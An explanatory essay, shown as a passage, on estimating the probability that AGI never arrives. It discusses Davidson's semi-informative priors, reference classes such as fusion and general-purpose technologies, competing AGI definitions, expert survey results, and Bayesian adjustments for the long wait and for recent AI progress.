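4. **What had to exist, and who had to be using it?** The threshold should match the one in the forecast. A rate of failure to reach routine use is far too high for a question about whether anyone will build a working example.

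5. **How long did the compiler wait?** A rate with no correction for late arrivals is only an unrealised share. If there is a correction, look for the assumed waiting times and try others.

6. **What happened to the unclear cases?** In its review of *The Year 2000*, Open Philanthropy notes that many of the forecasts were ambiguous and hard for judges to assess, so the 45% that judges called accurate depends partly on how they resolved the ambiguity.

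7. **Who did the grading?** One grader is not enough, particularly one writing to a headline. Smithsonian magazine's *What Isaac Asimov Thought 2014 Would Look Like* puts his forecast of mass boredom among those that were nearly spot-on, while Scientific American calls it one of his weirdest.

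## Applying the base rate to AGI

To estimate the chance that AGI never arrives, a forecaster has to start with the share of other predicted technologies that never arrive. Nobody can check AGI's future the way a reviewer can compare the machines Asimov predicted in 1964 with what people have built since. The forecaster then has to adjust that share for what is already known about AGI, which is that researchers have pursued it for 70 years without achieving it and have recently made rapid progress.

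### Davidson's 2021 estimate

In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson tried to forecast AGI from the record of other technologies. The report is now mainly of historical interest because it deliberately ignores how capable AI systems are. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the usual starting date for AI research, and has since learned only how much effort goes into the field and that AGI has not arrived.

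The method treats each year of research as a trial that might produce AGI. Its most important input is the first-trial probability, the chance of success in the first year. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of an event from how often it has happened so far, sets this at 50%. That would have given researchers a 91% chance of building AGI within their first ten years. Ambitious projects rarely succeed in their first year, so Davidson looks for a much lower number.

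If the first-trial probability is 1/K, then on the report's usual settings the chance of success in the next year is 1/(K + n) after n failed years. Multiplying the yearly chances of failure, most terms cancel, and the chance of AGI within the next h years is

P = h / (K + n + h − 1)

Davidson counts 64 failed years up to 2020, with 16 more years until 2036. The chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore 16/(K + 79), or 4.2% if K is 300.

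To choose K, Davidson compares AGI with four reference classes.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/300 (conservative) or 1/50 (optimistic) | Most |
| Technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Weakly |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
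| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

The 2020 class is a check on the method. Davidson assumes that scientific fields were pursuing ten transformative technologies in 2020 and expects less than half of one to arrive per decade, so the method shouldn't give each of them a high chance. The limit of 1/130 comes from assuming two transformative developments in history and adjusting for faster progress in modern times. It is a limit because AGI can't be more likely in a given year than a transformative development of any kind. The figure for conjectures is the yearly rate at which mathematicians have resolved them.

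Davidson calls all four arguments fairly weak and settles on 1/300, within a range of 1/1000 to 1/100. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors”* explains two other versions of the model, which replace the one-year trial with a 1% increase in total researcher-years or in the most computing power used to develop an AI system. Both inputs were growing fast, so more trials fit into each future year, and the central estimate for 2036 rises from 4% to 8% or 15%. Davidson's average over the versions is 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

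Davidson's weight of 10% to 20% on AGI being impossible is intuitive, and none of the four classes determines it. The weight makes a modest difference to the near-term forecast. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, an initial weight of 20% on impossibility lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.2%.

A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* rejected the whole approach because AGI has no clear-cut first trial, and so no sensible probability of succeeding at it. Davidson replies, in effect, that the trials are only a way to produce a spread of dates, and that other methods with similar inputs would give similar results. That seems right, but it means the results depend entirely on the inputs.

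Leaving out the state of the technology has also become a much more serious omission since 2021. After six more years without AGI, the formula puts the chance of AGI by 2036 at 10/379, or 2.6%. The forecast has fallen during the years in which AI improved most. Davidson acknowledges that, for some people, evidence about how close AGI is matters more than anything the model includes.

### Eleven successes and no failures

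The class that Davidson finds most informative is based on a list of 11 technological and scientific achievements, with a median completion time of 75 years. Every project on the list succeeded, so we can't use it to estimate how often such projects fail. The class is also defined to include only "feasible" goals, which excludes more failures, since people often discover that a goal was infeasible only by failing to reach it.

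The median is also biased. The 75-year figure is the typical wait among projects that finished, because a field that has pursued its central goal for 150 years without success has no completion time to include. The median wait would be longer if the list accounted for projects still running.

Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy admits the selection bias and says that the conservative estimate is meant to adjust for it. The table shows the effect of the adjustment and the first-trial probability that would match the 75-year median exactly.

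| First-trial probability | AGI within 50 years of effort | Within 100 years | By 2036, given none by 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 (optimistic) | 51% | 67% | 12% |
| 1/76 (matches the median) | 40% | 57% | 10% |
| 1/300 (conservative) | 14% | 25% | 4.2% |

Lowering the figure from 1/50 to 1/300 cuts the chance of AGI by 2036 by almost two-thirds. The optimistic figure, 1/50, is higher than even the uncorrected list's rate, so part of the cut only brings the figure down to that rate.

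The conservative first-trial probability of 1/300 allows for at most 16 or 17 failures missing from the list. It gives a 20% chance of success within 75 years, while about half of the 11 successes took that long or less. Those two figures agree if successes make up 40% of all such projects, which would mean 16 or 17 missing failures. The actual allowance is smaller because Davidson lowered the probability partly to reflect that AGI looks unusually ambitious.

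The adjustment does not change π, the estimated chance that AGI never arrives, which is still set by intuition. A lower first-trial probability delays AGI, but in this model AGI still arrives eventually unless it is impossible. Davidson therefore corrects for projects that may never succeed by assuming that AGI will take longer. This hardly matters for a forecast to 2036, but a forecaster who wanted the correction to affect π would have to find the failures missing from the reference class and decide which were permanent.

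Davidson suggests two ways of doing this as future research. One is to list goals that were as central to some scientific field as AGI is to AI research, and count how many the field achieved. The other is to collect predictions from about 1850 to 1920 that seemed crazy at the time, and count how many came true. Either count would replace the list of successes with a reference class that can include failures, but the compiler would still have to make the same scoring choices that Asimov's list required.

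### Which technologies AGI resembles

Sceptics often compare AGI with fusion power, space colonies and nanotechnology that could build almost anything from atoms. Enthusiasts have said each would bring abundance for everyone, and they have kept placing fusion and AGI a few decades away. Sceptics therefore put AGI in a class of grand promises with a poor record, and treat enthusiasm for it as a reason for caution.

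Predictions of runaway technological progress are also older than computers. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the historian Henry Adams noticed early in the twentieth century that coal output kept doubling, and extended the pattern to human thought. Adams expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. More recent believers in an approaching "Singularity", such as Ray Kurzweil, point to microchips instead of coal. Kurzweil accepts that each technology eventually levels off, but argues that new ones take over and keep the overall curve exponential.

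The grand-promise class has some impressive successes, however. Electricity, mass production, synthetic fertiliser and recorded music brought ordinary people in rich countries nearly the abundance that optimists had described. A compiler who counts a technology as a "grand promise" only until it arrives will exclude every success and so find that grand promises always fail.

People who expect AGI prefer to compare it with goals that had serious funding, measurable progress and an existence proof, meaning something in nature that already does what the technology is meant to do. Many technologies never arrive only because nobody funds them. Measurable progress lets researchers tell which methods work. The existence proof for AGI is the human brain, which performs every cognitive task in the definition of AGI, so a system that can do them is physically possible.

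Open Philanthropy's report also uses the brain in two ways to estimate roughly how much computation might be enough for AGI. One compares the computation used to develop an AI system with what a brain performs while a person grows up, and gives an 8.9% to 16% chance of AGI by 2036, depending on spending. The other uses the far larger amount that evolution would have needed to produce the brain, and gives 13% to 22%. Both ranges are higher than the 4.2% from counting years, partly because computing power has grown so fast.

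But fusion also meets all three conditions. Governments have funded it for decades, researchers can measure the energy a machine releases, and the Sun is an existence proof. One machine has achieved net fusion energy. Yet fusion is the sceptics' favourite example of a technology that never arrives. Funding, progress and an existence proof rule out some reasons a technology might never arrive, but high cost, a ban or a better rival could still stop it.

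Some sceptics also reject the existence proof because a brain is living tissue and an AI system is not. Fisher and Severini list the possibility of non-biological intelligence among the main disagreements between sceptics and "transformationalists", their name for people who expect AI to profoundly change society. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the founders of the 1956 project only conjectured that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence, and argues that calling it a conjecture let them avoid having to support it. The objection is stronger against claims that machines will think as people do than against a definition based on tasks, because we can ask whether a machine can do an accountant's work without settling whether it is intelligent.

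Bender also denies that "artificial intelligence" names a coherent set of technologies. Chess programs, protein-structure predictors, translation software and face-matching systems share a label that Bender thinks has always served as marketing. If so, seventy years of successes under that label don't amount to progress towards one goal, and AGI may not belong in the class of "well-funded goals with measurable progress". The objection is weaker for the period since single language models began to translate, write software and answer technical questions, because progress on those tasks now comes from improving the same system.

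In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor class AI with general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet, and argue against treating it as a separate, possibly superintelligent species. Every technology in this class arrived, so the class can't be used to estimate the share of predicted technologies that never arrive. It is relevant to how quickly people put a technology to use once it exists.

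Each side can accuse the other, often fairly, of choosing a reference class to suit a conclusion it had already reached. Fisher and Severini argue that the dispute depends less on technical knowledge than on metaphors and beliefs about how history works. They cite the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists about AI to temperament and described himself as "mildly depressed". But a class can be relevant whatever the motive for choosing it. The useful test is whether someone would keep the same rule after seeing which other technologies it admits. A sceptic who uses the rule "promises of abundance" must include electricity in the class, while an optimist who uses "funded goals with an existence proof" must include fusion.

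A forecaster can also use several reference classes and weight them by relevance, as Davidson did for timing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50% of grand promises and 10% of funded goals with measurable progress are never realized. Giving the grand promises a quarter of the weight produces a 20% chance that AGI never arrives, and giving them three-quarters produces 40%. If the forecaster publishes the weights, critics can at least see how much the estimate depends on them.

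### Whether AGI has already arrived

If AGI already exists, the chance that it never arrives is zero. People can agree completely about what today's systems do and still disagree about whether any of them is AGI. Those who say AGI exists usually emphasise breadth, since one model can now do useful work in many unrelated fields, while those who disagree usually ask for reliability across whole jobs.

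To compare AGI forecasts, the forecasting company FutureSearch defines AGI as machines that can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. The company admits that applying this definition to some of the forecasters is a stretch. The table lists it with three other definitions and a judgement on whether AI had met each by early December 2026.

| Source | What AI must be able to do | Met? |
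|---|---|---|
| Fisher and Severini | Match or surpass human-level intelligence across a range of tasks | Arguably yes |
| FutureSearch | Automate most purely cognitive work, with better quality, speed and cost | Probably not |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on 90% of useful non-physical tasks | No |
| Open Philanthropy | Match any human at virtually any cognitive task, at no greater cost | No |

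Fisher and Severini say they don't intend their definition to be precise, and it is loose enough that a system with serious weaknesses could meet it. The last two definitions are much harder to meet because one important failure is enough to disqualify a system. An AI system that outperformed lawyers, accountants and programmers but not historians would not be AGI by the Forecasting Research Institute's definition.

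The evidence on current systems is mixed, which makes these differences matter. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These problems are among the most famous in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the one on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, according to Live Science that month.

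AI has also taken on longer practical tasks faster than many forecasters expected. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast the length of software tasks, measured by how long they take a human expert, that AI could complete 80% of the time. The figure was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. A model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. By December, the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

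Open-ended work has gone less well. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a growing gap between tasks whose success is easy to verify and those whose success is not. They gave frontier AI agents open-ended AI research to do, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. An agent can use a proof checker to find out whether a proof works, but it has no comparable way to check whether a research question was worth asking. AI research is a mainly non-physical occupation, so a system that can't do it fails the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, however much mathematics it can do. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly with better models, so this result could soon be out of date.

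Kapoor and colleagues also expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast society changes. For instance, AI may find promising drugs much sooner, but clinical trials will still take years. They treat this as a reason to look for faster ways of testing drugs, rather than as proof that AI will have little effect.

Their argument affects a base rate mainly through what counts as arrival. Slow hospitals and cautious regulators can delay widespread use of AGI by decades without affecting whether anyone builds it.

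AI's effects could also come before AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave, on average, a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will matter more than electricity did, on a scale whose next level includes agriculture. Their median forecasts imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Averages and medians aren't strictly comparable, but many of these experts seem to think AI could transform society without meeting the panel's definition of AGI. A forecaster who waits for agreement that AGI exists could therefore record "not yet" long after most of the predicted consequences have arrived. Changes in the definition could even make it seem that AGI never arrives, unless forecasters write down their definition now and keep it.

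### How surveys treat "never"

Most published AGI forecasts give dates without stating the chance that AGI never arrives. According to Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*, for example, the head of Anthropic puts "powerful AI" one or two years away. FutureSearch describes how forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved their expected dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

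The Forecasting Research Institute's median of 80% for AGI this century leaves at most 20% for "never". The true figure could be much lower because the question was about agreement among the panel. A respondent who is certain that somebody will build AGI, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the panel will never agree about it, should answer 90%, even though that respondent gives "never" a 0% chance. Comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which presents the panel, show that it had to revise an earlier report because of an error involving a question that asked respondents to predict other people's views.

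A median also doesn't show how much people disagree. Murphy and colleagues found that, across all the panel's questions, about half of the variation in expert forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. A median of 80% could come from experts who nearly all say 80%, or from a group in which some say 99% and others, who take permanent non-arrival very seriously, say 30%.

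Davidson's central estimate gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2100. Most of the remaining 80% is the chance that it arrives later, and only a small part is the chance that it is impossible. The panel had seen what AI could do in 2026 and Davidson's hypothetical forecaster had not, so the gap between Davidson's 20% and the panel's 80% mostly reflects evidence about progress and has little bearing on π.

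Japan's Delphi surveys come closer to asking the right question, because they have let experts answer that a topic "will not be realised". The twelfth survey, published in May 2025, includes a topic on general-purpose AI at or above the level of an expert. Kishimoto and Tomizawa report that respondents gave it an importance score of 79. About a quarter of AI topics across all the surveys reached 80. Their analysis covers importance but not the share of respondents who answered "will not be realised". Any estimate of the chance that AGI never arrives should take that share into account, and it may be in NISTEP's full report on the survey.

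Even that figure would need careful interpretation. If 15% of experts answer "will not be realised", the typical expert doesn't necessarily see a 15% chance of that, because the other 85% may each have had serious doubts but had to choose a date. Kurogi (2025) explains in *第12回科学技術予測調査* that the survey also covers only developments that could be realised within 30 years. And the experts answered before most of the recent progress. NISTEP's *第12回科学技術予測調査の概要* (2024) lists the questionnaire as scheduled for June to September 2024.

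### Adjusting for the 70-year wait

The share of past predicted technologies that never arrived gives the chance, at the time of a prediction, that the technology will never arrive. For AGI, the chance is now higher than that share, because AGI was predicted decades ago and still hasn't arrived, while some of the technologies that do arrive take less time than that.

Suppose that 100 technologies resemble AGI, that ten of them will never arrive, and that half of the other 90 take longer to arrive than we have waited for AGI so far. After that same wait, 45 have arrived and 55 have not. Ten of those 55 never will, so a technology that has not yet arrived has an 18% chance of never arriving, up from 10% at the start. If 40 of the 100 were never going to arrive, 30 would have arrived by then and 70 would not, and the chance would rise from 40% to 57%.

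The general formula is

P(never | not yet) = π / (π + (1 − π)S)

S is the share of eventual arrivals that take longer than AGI has taken so far. The table shows how much the result depends on S.

| Never share before the wait (π) | S = 80% | S = 50% | S = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 18% | 53% |
| 20% | 24% | 33% | 71% |
| 40% | 45% | 57% | 87% |

An S of about 50% is reasonable if the wait began in 1956. Davidson's 11 successes took a median of 75 years, so at least half of them were unfinished after 70. Exponential waiting times with a mean of 100 years also give an S of about 50%. With a mean of 30 years, S would be only 10%, and even a forecaster who began with a low never share would now think that AGI will probably never arrive.

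The wait could also be counted from a later date. Open Philanthropy's report considers starting in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable, on the view that earlier failures are weak evidence about what researchers can do with enough computing power. With a mean wait of 100 years, S is then about 77%, and a prior chance of 10% that AGI never arrives rises only to 13%.

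Davidson's treatment of impossibility follows the same logic. An initial 20% weight on AGI being impossible grew by 2020 to 23% with a first-trial probability of 1/300, 37% with 1/50, and 67% with 1/10. People who expected AGI sooner should have raised their estimate that it is impossible by more when it did not arrive. Davidson found the larger increases implausible and took them as evidence against high first-trial probabilities. This is reasonable for someone more confident that AGI is possible than that it should have been easy.

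If the reference class contains only technologies that were still missing after 70 years, the share of them that never arrive already reflects that wait, so adjusting for it again would count it twice.

### Adjusting for recent progress

The wait so far reflects only that AGI has not yet arrived. Evidence of progress in AI can lower the estimated chance that AGI never arrives by much more than the wait raises it. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more likely such progress is if AGI is achievable than if it isn't. Suppose, for illustration, that it is ten times as likely. No study has measured this factor.

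If a forecaster starts with a 30% chance that AGI will never arrive, the odds of "never" are 30 to 70. Evidence that is ten times more likely if AGI is achievable than if it isn't changes the odds to 30 to 700, so the chance of "never" falls to 30/730, or about 4%.

That calculation equates "never" with "unachievable", but AGI could be achievable and still never arrive because of a permanent ban or a lack of demand. Suppose the 30% consists of a 20% chance that AGI can't be built and a 10% chance that people could build it but never do. Impressive AI systems are just as likely in the second case as in a future where AGI arrives, so they aren't evidence against the second case.

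| How much likelier the evidence is if AGI is achievable | All 30% is "can't be built" | 20% "can't be built", 10% "could be but never is" |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 30% | 30% |
| 2 times | 18% | 22% |
| 10 times | 4% | 15% |
| 100 times | 0.4% | 13% |

The last column can't fall below 12.5%, however strong the evidence that AGI is achievable. A forecaster would need evidence about politics and demand to justify a lower estimate. For instance, large investments and a billion users would be evidence against a lack of demand, but they might make a ban more or less likely.

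The disagreement about open-ended tasks affects the choice of factor. Someone who thinks AI could hardly have solved a Millennium Prize Problem unless AGI were achievable might choose a factor of ten or more. Someone who thinks the real obstacle is judgement in work that nobody can easily check would expect great progress in mathematics and programming whether or not AGI is achievable, and might choose a factor of two. The chance of "never" would then still be 18%, even if all of it concerned feasibility.

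The factors for separate breakthroughs can be multiplied only if the breakthroughs are independent given each possibility. Two such breakthroughs with a factor of ten each would make a combined factor of 100. But a proof of a famous theorem and a better score on a programming test may both result from the same improvement in training, in which case the second adds little evidence.

A forecaster can update on both the wait and the progress. If the forecaster starts at 30% with S at 50%, the wait raises the chance of "never" to 46%. The effect of progress can then be calculated, assuming the original 30% was entirely the chance that AGI is unachievable. If the evidence of progress is ten times as likely when AGI is achievable but hasn't yet arrived as when it is unachievable, the chance of "never" falls to 8%. If the evidence is only twice as likely, the chance falls back to 30%.
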